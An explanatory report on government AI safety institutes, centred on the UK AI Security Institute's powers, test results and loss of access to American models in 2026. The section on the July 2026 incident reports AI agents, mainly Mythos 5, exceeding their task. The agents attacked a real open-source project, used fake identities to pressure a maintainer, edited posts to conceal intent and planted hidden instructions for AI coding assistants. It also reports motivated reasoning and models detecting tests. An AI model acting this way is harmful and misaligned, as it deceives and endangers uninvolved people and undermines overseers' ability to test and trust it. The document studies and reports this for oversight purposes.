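# Government AI safety institutes: their mandates, their powers and their links to AI legislation

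## What a government AI safety institute is, and the powers it can hold

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now run something similar, not always under that name. Their staff try to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or grow a dangerous pathogen, and how easily a user could get round the developer's protections. Most institutes depend on companies' goodwill, because they cannot make a company hand over a model or stop a release if they find something alarming. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which has legal powers over developers. Legislators elsewhere have proposed similar powers.

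### Frontier models

The institutes concentrate on general-purpose models, which can do tasks as varied as writing software, answering chemistry questions and planning a holiday. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, so a model that qualified in 2023 may no longer qualify. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published that year, 28 countries and the European Union described frontier models as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day.

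There is no agreed way to measure this, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in *Safety first?* (2024). Legislators need a definite threshold, so they usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses large-scale risks, though the developer may argue otherwise. Korea set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and added two conditions, one about the state of the art and one about severity. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that a model trained with an amount of compute between the two thresholds falls into the EU's stricter tier but outside Korea's class. Some laws instead use the developer's revenue or what a model can do in tests.

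### Why governments began to test

Until 2023, AI companies did nearly all the safety testing of their own models. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that companies were racing to build the best model first and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". There are also some tests that even an honest company cannot run. For example, judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work requires knowledge that governments keep secret.

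Sunak chose "not to rush to regulate" and proposed no law, arguing that nobody could write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand. That choice explains much about the institutes that followed, because their founders also wanted to understand AI first and decide later what powers the institutes should have.

A week after the speech, Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. China was among the countries that endorsed the summit's declaration. On the second day, a smaller group met without China to discuss testing. It included ten countries, the EU and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that models should be tested before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders ran some of the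 tests. The statement set out plans, and companies took on no legal duty by joining it.

Japan set up its institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treated the British, American and Japanese bodies as one type: technical teams inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. But the British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff, and the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

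### The international network

In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has ten members.

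| Member | Body |
|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| European Union | EU AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute, in an agency of the economy ministry |
| Kenya | A member without a named institute in the network's announcements |
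| Korea | Korea Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, formerly just the Digital Trust Centre |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 |
| United States | The US centre in the Commerce Department: first the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI from June 2025, CAISSI from autumn 2026 |

The institutes' names are not entirely settled. Schwab and colleagues report that Canada has renamed its institute after the network, but the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), an official statement from October, still used the old name. Schwab and colleagues also count institutes in Germany, India and Switzerland, none of which is a member of the network in its own right.

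The network has no authority over anyone. Its members compare methods, and in Seoul in July 2026 they completed their first guide to best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators and covers topics such as choosing test questions and getting a model to perform at its best. These details matter because two institutes that test the same model in different ways can easily get different results, and a government that wants to act on another country's result has to know how that country's testers got it.

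### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of the properties of a model that bear on safety. It can measure three rather different things.

One thing institutes test for is dangerous ability, meaning what a model can do if somebody wants it to. They usually test for help with cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and autonomous action, in which the model carries out long chains of steps without a human in between. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, an account of AISI's work up to November 2024 by its director and its chief technology officer, describes three methods. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model to get a quick estimate of its ability. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through a scenario with the model in depth. Human uplift studies resemble drug trials. Testers give the model to novices or students, set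 them a task related to some harm, and measure how much better they do with its help. This method comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know, since a model may recite a textbook perfectly and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. It is also rare. Schwab and colleagues found it in two of 136 provisions on evaluation in twenty jurisdictions.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. For instance, developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block certain answers. Testers attack these measures and record what it takes to break them. This result is separate from the result of testing the model's abilities, because a model may be able to explain how to make a toxin but refuse to do so. The risk then depends on how reliably it refuses.

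Testers also examine how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to cause harm. They look for attempts to deceive the people in charge, copy itself or resist correction. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) already listed this area of testing, when it was mostly a worry about the future. In July 2026 AISI disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

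An evaluation can show that a model is able to write a working attack, but a failed attempt does not prove that it cannot, because the testers may have asked badly. For this reason, the British government said from the start that its institute would not declare any system safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised three more objections. Developers can train a model on the test questions. They can change a model after the test, and small changes may undo its safety features. Safety also depends on the product and the people using it, which a laboratory test of the bare model leaves out. The first two are practical problems that secret questions and repeated tests partly address. The third matters most for harms like bias or bad advice, which depend heavily on the setting. It matters less for weapons knowledge, because every product built on a model inherits what the model learned in training.

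### Six powers

What a public body can do about any of this depends on its powers. Six matter here, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. To test public models and publish the results. Consumer magazines do this when they buy washing machines in a shop and rank them. They need nobody's permission.
2. To test before release by agreement. A carmaker may lend a journalist a new car ahead of the launch, or may decide not to.
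3. To demand information. Aviation authorities oblige airlines to report near misses, even when nobody got hurt.
4. To demand access. A food inspector can walk into a restaurant kitchen and open the fridge, and need not take the owner's word for what is in it.
5. To order changes or stop a release. A medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug, and then the company may not sell it.
6. To fine. Financial regulators fine banks that neglect their checks for money laundering.

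This order is approximate, since a ban on release could cost a company far more than a fine. But fines also help enforce the three powers listed before them, because a company can treat a demand as a request if there is no penalty for ignoring it.

The AI Security Institute used the first power in 2026 to compare the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap gives defenders an idea of how long they have before a new ability spreads. However, the test comes after the release, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

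Most institutes go no further than testing by agreement, which happens early enough to matter but has a mixed record. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised AISI early access before the Bletchley summit. By May 2024, according to press reports cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four major developers had failed to give it for their latest models. Six months later, Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI to test their most advanced models. These accounts can both be right, because companies grant voluntary access when it suits them. Governments still use such agreements. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a call in Paris that commits them to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta did not join, and it was unclear how the commitments would be enforced, according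 to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, a Canadian news report.

The last four powers require a law that grants them, and few institutes have one. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions, leaving out the United States and China. Eleven had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU AI Office could act on its findings.

The Ada Lovelace Institute sees an institute's lack of power to block a release as a defect, because it thinks testing means little without that power. It compares the situation to drug testing under standards that the drug company sets, with no regulator able to refuse approval. Araujo and colleagues see some merit in the weakness. Without regulatory duties, the first institutes stayed small, quick and out of political fights, and companies probably cooperated in part because they knew that a government could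 legislate if they refused. That leverage lasts only as long as companies believe legislation is a real possibility. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because a drug regulator knows roughly what results a drug needs in a trial, while most of the rules that Schwab and colleagues collected name a kind of test without saying what counts as passing it. A body with the power to refuse a frontier model would first have to decide what the grounds for refusal were.

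### Institute, regulator and standards body

An AI safety institute tests AI systems and reports the results, but people often mistake it for a regulator or a standards body. Bicycle helmet safety involves all three roles. A standards body specifies how a laboratory should drop a helmet and how much force may reach the head. The laboratory, like an institute, does the tests and reports the results. A regulator takes helmets that fail off the market, and it is the only one of the three that a manufacturer has to obey.

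The institutes are fairly clear that they are not regulators. The British government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Myuhng-Joo Kim, head of the Korean institute, called it "not a regulator but … a sherpa" in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

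These jobs are easy to confuse because one organisation can do two of them. The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for measurement and standards. NIST convenes groups that write early, fairly complete versions of AI standards, which it calls "zero drafts". These then go into a process that the private sector leads. Companies can ignore the final standard unless a law or a contract requires them to follow it. The EU AI Office combines different roles, testing models and enforcing the law on those who make them.

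### Statutory footing and the power to compel

An institute has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it in law and sets its tasks. It has the power to compel when the law lets it demand information, access or action and penalises refusal. An act can grant one without the other, though politicians tend to promise them together. Ilott and Leung welcomed the British government's plan for a statutory footing as a step towards "the power and independence" that AISI needed.

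A law can establish an AI safety institute without giving it any power over companies. Suppose a country's parliament passes an act that creates an institute, gives its director a fixed term, guarantees its budget, and requires it to test the most capable AI models and report to parliament every year. Ministers cannot close the institute or change its mission by announcement alone. The institute then hears that a company is about to release a powerful new model, and asks for two weeks of access beforehand. The company refuses, and the institute cannot compel it because the act places duties on the institute but none on companies. The staff wait for the release, buy a subscription, and publish their findings a month after the public got the model.

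A clause requiring developers to give the institute access on request, or pay a fine, would have changed the outcome. Parliament could put that clause in a general product safety law, without passing a separate act for the institute, and let a minister assign the work to a small team in the ministry. That team could demand access to the model before launch, although the next minister could dissolve the team.

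## The UK AI Security Institute: what it examines and on what terms

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the largest and best-funded government AI safety institutes, but it was not set up by statute and has no legal power to compel anyone. It is a division of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can redirect it without asking parliament, and did so in February 2025.

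### Staff, money and remit

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express, reports that AISI has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. The US centre was due to get about $10 million that year. The British figure probably covers more than one year, so the gap is narrower than it looks, but it is still wide. Some of AISI's staff came from the intelligence agencies and others from universities and AI companies. Adam Beaumont was the director at the end of 2025, when AISI published his review of the year.

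Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He had set up a criminal misuse team there to work with the Home Office, and had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

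AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that the department was dealing with those in other ways, such as a scheme that supports methods of reducing discrimination by AI. AISI also does not examine copyright, so other bodies must decide whether a developer had the right to copy the books it trained a model on.

The reason Kyle gave in the letter for leaving bias out was "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", which another minister might read differently. He did not mention that laboratory tests of a model on its own are a poor way to find bias, which is a decent technical argument for leaving it out.

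In practice the remit stayed wider than the new name suggests. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* set out an early plan that included research, under the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, on how AI systems affect the people who talk to them. AISI has continued this kind of work since the renaming, studying whether chatbots misinform voters, how models persuade people, and how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the person asking. Kyle also kept the older concern that a model might do harm without a criminal directing it.

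### One test, from agreement to publication

In its first year, AISI chose to examine systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the moment, as it explained in October 2024. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the major companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Some of these are standing partnerships. AISI extended one with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced another with Microsoft that covers dangerous abilities and safeguards. A company can withdraw without breaking the law, and in September 2026 AISI temporarily lost access to American models.

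Developers usually give AISI more access than customers get. AISI can test models without the cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, because tests with them on would mostly measure the filters rather than the underlying model. AISI also sometimes gets early access to a model. When it tested three Anthropic models for signs that they would misbehave given the chance, one was a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

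AISI begins testing a model's hacking ability with short exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. A model that does well moves on to a cyber range, a simulated computer network where it has to carry out a long, multi-step attack without help. Meanwhile, a red team tries to get forbidden answers out of the model with its safeguards switched on.

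The amount of effort testers put in affects a model's score. AISI once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, even though the model itself had not changed. When a test has to be finished before a launch, a low score might only mean that the testers ran out of time.

AISI sends its findings to the developer privately. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, this happens before wider release so that the company can strengthen its safeguards. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, told the New York Times. The developer decides what to fix, whether to delay the launch, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

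The public learns about some of this, usually from AISI's blog. In 2026 AISI published results for several named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. At other times it publishes only combined results, and it keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret so that nobody can use them as instructions. Secrecy is sensible for a task about a pathogen. The reason for not telling the public which company's safeguards were weak is less clear, although companies might be slower to volunteer their models if every bad result appeared under their name.

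AISI has no right to see models that a company uses only internally, although its red team has tested the systems that some companies use to monitor their own AI. It might not see the final version of a model, and it knows little about how companies train their models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers tried to explain why a model had behaved badly. They could read its full chain of thought, the text that a model writes for itself while it works through a problem. But they lacked information about its training, so they could offer only indirect evidence for the cause.

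### What the tests have found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest public account of the results. It draws on two years of work and more than 30 systems. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. The figures below are for the best models at each date.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% completed, late 2023 | 50% completed, 2025 |
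| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed, late 2023 | Over 40% completed, mid-2025 |
| Length of cyber task that a model completes half the time | Under ten minutes of expert work, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below the score of people with PhDs, 2022 | About 60% above it, 2025 |
| Simplified steps towards copying itself to other computers | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% success, summer 2025 |

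The biology result covers only written questions, but AISI has better evidence. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. The last finding is weaker, because the people who asked more questions may have been more determined.

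The self-replication figure also needs care, because AISI's tasks were simplified versions of the real-world steps, and models were much better at the early ones, such as getting money and computing power, than at installing themselves somewhere and staying there. At that point AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself without being told to, or caught one deliberately doing badly on a test. A few months later, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case.

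On safeguards, AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal one works for many kinds of request. AISI also compared two leading systems released six months apart, using only requests about biological weapons. Encouragingly, the time an expert needed to break them rose from ten minutes for the earlier system to more than seven hours for the later one.

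But those were two unnamed systems in the category that companies defend best. Outside biology, AISI found much less progress, and simple, widely known methods still worked on some very recent models. AISI also compared ability with resistance to attack across many models and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, meaning differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance). Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

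Open-weight models are a different problem because their users can remove the safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that they lagged four to seven months behind closed models. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on the range as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the range. But one long run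 on the range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

AISI treats the range result as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made little effort to get their best performance. Nobody knows whether the gap will keep shrinking. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and open models had not yet matched them.

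Later in July, AISI and the US centre tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was already available as a service, and Moonshot planned to release the weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. This was about the last point at which a test could have helped someone with the power to stop the release of the weights, but AISI could only tell people what to expect.

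### Mythos and Fable 5

One of the jumps in April came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. On expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was also the first to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

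Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. It gave the model to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. AISI probably deserves little credit for this decision, which Anthropic announced before AISI's results came out. But a company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, and AISI's findings gave outsiders a separate reason to believe that the danger was real. Security experts cited the findings widely.

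The next models were Mythos 5, which Anthropic again restricted, and Fable 5, which it meant for general release with cyber safeguards. AISI also tested Fable 5 before launch, and Anthropic released it although testing had found weaknesses. The US government, not AISI, held up both models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the government imposed export controls on them over national security concerns, and Anthropic had to suspend access. By 30 June the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic could then sell Fable 5 more widely, while Mythos 5 went back to a limited group of approved American organisations.

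So Anthropic could hold a model back, and so could Washington. AISI had tested the models and could do neither.

Releasing a model with known weaknesses does not by itself show that Anthropic ignored its testers. If AISI can break every system it tests, every release has known weaknesses, and a rule against such releases would ban all frontier models. A release is better judged by how hard the weakness is to exploit, how much harm would follow, and whether the company repairs it. Developers can reasonably reply to their critics that they fix what AISI reports. In May 2026, shortly after his team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, Davies said that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

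There is probably a lot of truth in this, since a company has its own reasons to fix a weakness that a friendly expert finds before a criminal does. But outsiders cannot check it well, because the reports are private and no public list shows which weaknesses a company fixed, which it left, and how long it took. The improvement from ten minutes to seven hours does not prove it either, because the two times come from different systems and companies had been adding new layers of defence for their own reasons. Nobody can say how much of the gain was due to AISI.

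AISI's finding that good safeguards mostly come from effort raises a more serious difficulty. The companies that work closely with AISI are likely to be the ones already making that effort. A company that cares little about safeguards can decline the test, or take it and do little about the result, and AISI cannot make it do more. People who want to give AISI legal powers usually have this kind of company in mind.

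### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the institute's testing systems through an anonymity network. Within minutes, staff were reading the records of the test running there. They found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project run by people who had nothing to do with the test.

AISI was running a routine test to compare an old cyber range with a new one, and had run seven models on them 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

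The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that others will install. The agent researched the project's maintainers, proposed its code, and then created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that several cases had come close to causing harm.

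The agent had a hard task and kept looking for a way to finish it. Nobody had told it to deceive people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage from its reasoning: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." (GitHub is the website where programmers share code.) The agent then seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise anyway.

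AISI's choices made this possible. It had given the agent open internet access to download tools, so the agent did not break out of anything. The cyber classifiers were off. In some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared to the agent to have no permitted solution, though other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not needed that instruction. AISI had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable, and it wrote that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

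AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. However, the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing in place to monitor the agents as they worked.

#### Was it the model or the test?

Anthropic first responded that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate such agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). That response places at least some of the responsibility on the test. AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately, shared their findings along the way, and published on the same day in October.

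Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to submit its code. A long-running agent cannot keep all its work in view, so it regularly writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's replies so that nobody could get hurt. With all 16 pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

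When the researchers stopped after about four edits and asked the model about the attack, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet while working, it repeatedly gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning". They found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite view. Confusion alone would probably have produced mistakes in both directions.

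They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Five other models ranged from 0% to 8%, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 did it in 0.3%. In Anthropic's own replays of the original incident, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time from one point in the transcript, against 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic had an incentive to blame the test, so its finding that other models mostly behaved better in the same situation is fairly strong evidence that something was wrong with Mythos 5.

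The low scores of the newer models are harder to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of attempts that somebody might be testing its conduct. The newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra posed a related problem because it stated in 89% of attempts that the results it was getting were fake. This matters a lot to an institute that depends on tests, because it wants to know what a model does when it does not think anyone is checking.

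#### Who supervises the tester

AISI asks developers for models without the filters they normally have on release, and until July it connected these models to the internet. For this kind of risk, testing a model can be more dangerous than releasing it with its filters on.

The checks that worked in July were AISI's own security team and a stranger who read code carefully before accepting it. Afterwards AISI informed GitHub and the people affected, published an account within about a week, and asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the case. AISI chose the reviewer, worked out the scope of the review with METR, and agreed with Anthropic which researchers could see the full transcripts. These terms are close to those on which developers let AISI examine them, and they have the same weakness because they depend on the willingness of the body being examined.

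AISI was willing, and it reported its mistakes frankly. But the incident complicates the case for giving it stronger powers. A law requiring companies to give AISI their most capable models with the safeguards removed would put more of those models in its laboratory, so the law would also need to cover how AISI contains them and who inspects AISI.

AISI has since stopped allowing open internet access by default in its cyber tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and staff who want it for a test have to justify it. AISI also began to introduce monitoring that can block an agent mid-run, and to search its past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. When it published its October investigation, it was still sharing transcripts with METR for the outside review.

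## How the UK institute lost and regained access to American models in 2026

AISI's agreements are with companies, most of them American, and the US government may object to their sharing a model. In September 2026, according to press reports, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. In October the British government announced that AISI was testing the latest models. AISI has confirmed that it missed one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Much of the rest of this account comes from anonymous officials.

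### Restrictions before September

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had already shown that Washington might decide who could use American models. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, imposed them in a letter to Anthropic on 12 June. The letter, quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, barred "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States" from both models. That included Anthropic's foreign employees and, read literally, AISI's British staff. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulty of complying.

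Later that month the White House tried a softer method. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. One of the offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director, later made the request about AISI too. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

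In July, researchers told MPs that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). A day after their briefing, the Commons science committee published a similar warning, which extended to access provided by allies.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the model had relaxed safeguards and only approved partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it. All of the partners were American. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was working with the US government to bring in more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

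The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, but by May 2024 press reports had already described developers failing to give AISI early access. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic did not explain its decision.

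Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, confirmed the gap in access that month in a letter to a Commons committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as writing that, as Anthropic had made clear, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". This is the firmest evidence of the episode because a named official put it in writing to parliament. The quoted passage does not include Anthropic's reason for limiting access to US organisations.

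De Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his assurance that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which is a weaker claim than saying it could test every leading model.

On 9 September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the Financial Times report. Burnham neither confirmed nor denied it, replying that AI posed risks to national security and might also offer solutions. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* also quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, "only last week". OpenAI was therefore giving AISI access at about the time Anthropic was keeping its new model inside the United States.

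Burnham's caution may have been routine. In January an MP had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There are decent commercial and security reasons for that policy, but it makes it hard for parliament to tell whether a company has refused access or the government is just following its usual practice.

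MPs also had trouble getting AISI to meet them. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had left the committee's meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed a date when the committee's members would be away. The letter did not mention Mythos 5.1.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

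The request is fairly well established, since the reporting has sources in both governments, but its connection to Mythos 5.1 is less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated in October that the request had led Anthropic to withhold the model. Politico had reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. LBC may well be right, but Anthropic had lost all its customers for two models because of the June order, so it had reason to keep the next Mythos model in the United States even without a request.

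The number of models that AISI missed is also uncertain. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took the Politico report to mean that AISI would not get to test the new models. The companies did not confirm this, and ministers never said that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express pointed out in October.

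The American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and make sure that US systems were secure before partners got the models. The companies were American, the official said, and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The request makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives a head start to whoever has it first, and a government would want to repair its own systems before anyone else gets the model. The request also became public a day after Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. AISI's own accident in July could have been another argument for caution.

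On the other hand, AISI is an unlikely attacker, and it reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer, which helps American users too. Even a short delay could make its work much less useful. If the American review lasted until the week of the launch, the developer would have no time to fix anything AISI found.

GPT-6 Astra also fits the official's account only if American testers finished testing it before AISI began. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

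In a mild response, the British government stressed that AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and said the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". It did not dispute that Washington could go first. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who was at the United Nations in New York that week to argue for a single set of global AI standards, with a leading role for AISI. Donald Trump, whom he met there on 22 September, dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

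### Access returns in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Narayan, who now sat in cabinet as AI minister. The next day Narayan said in a speech in London that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, some at the United Nations and some at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

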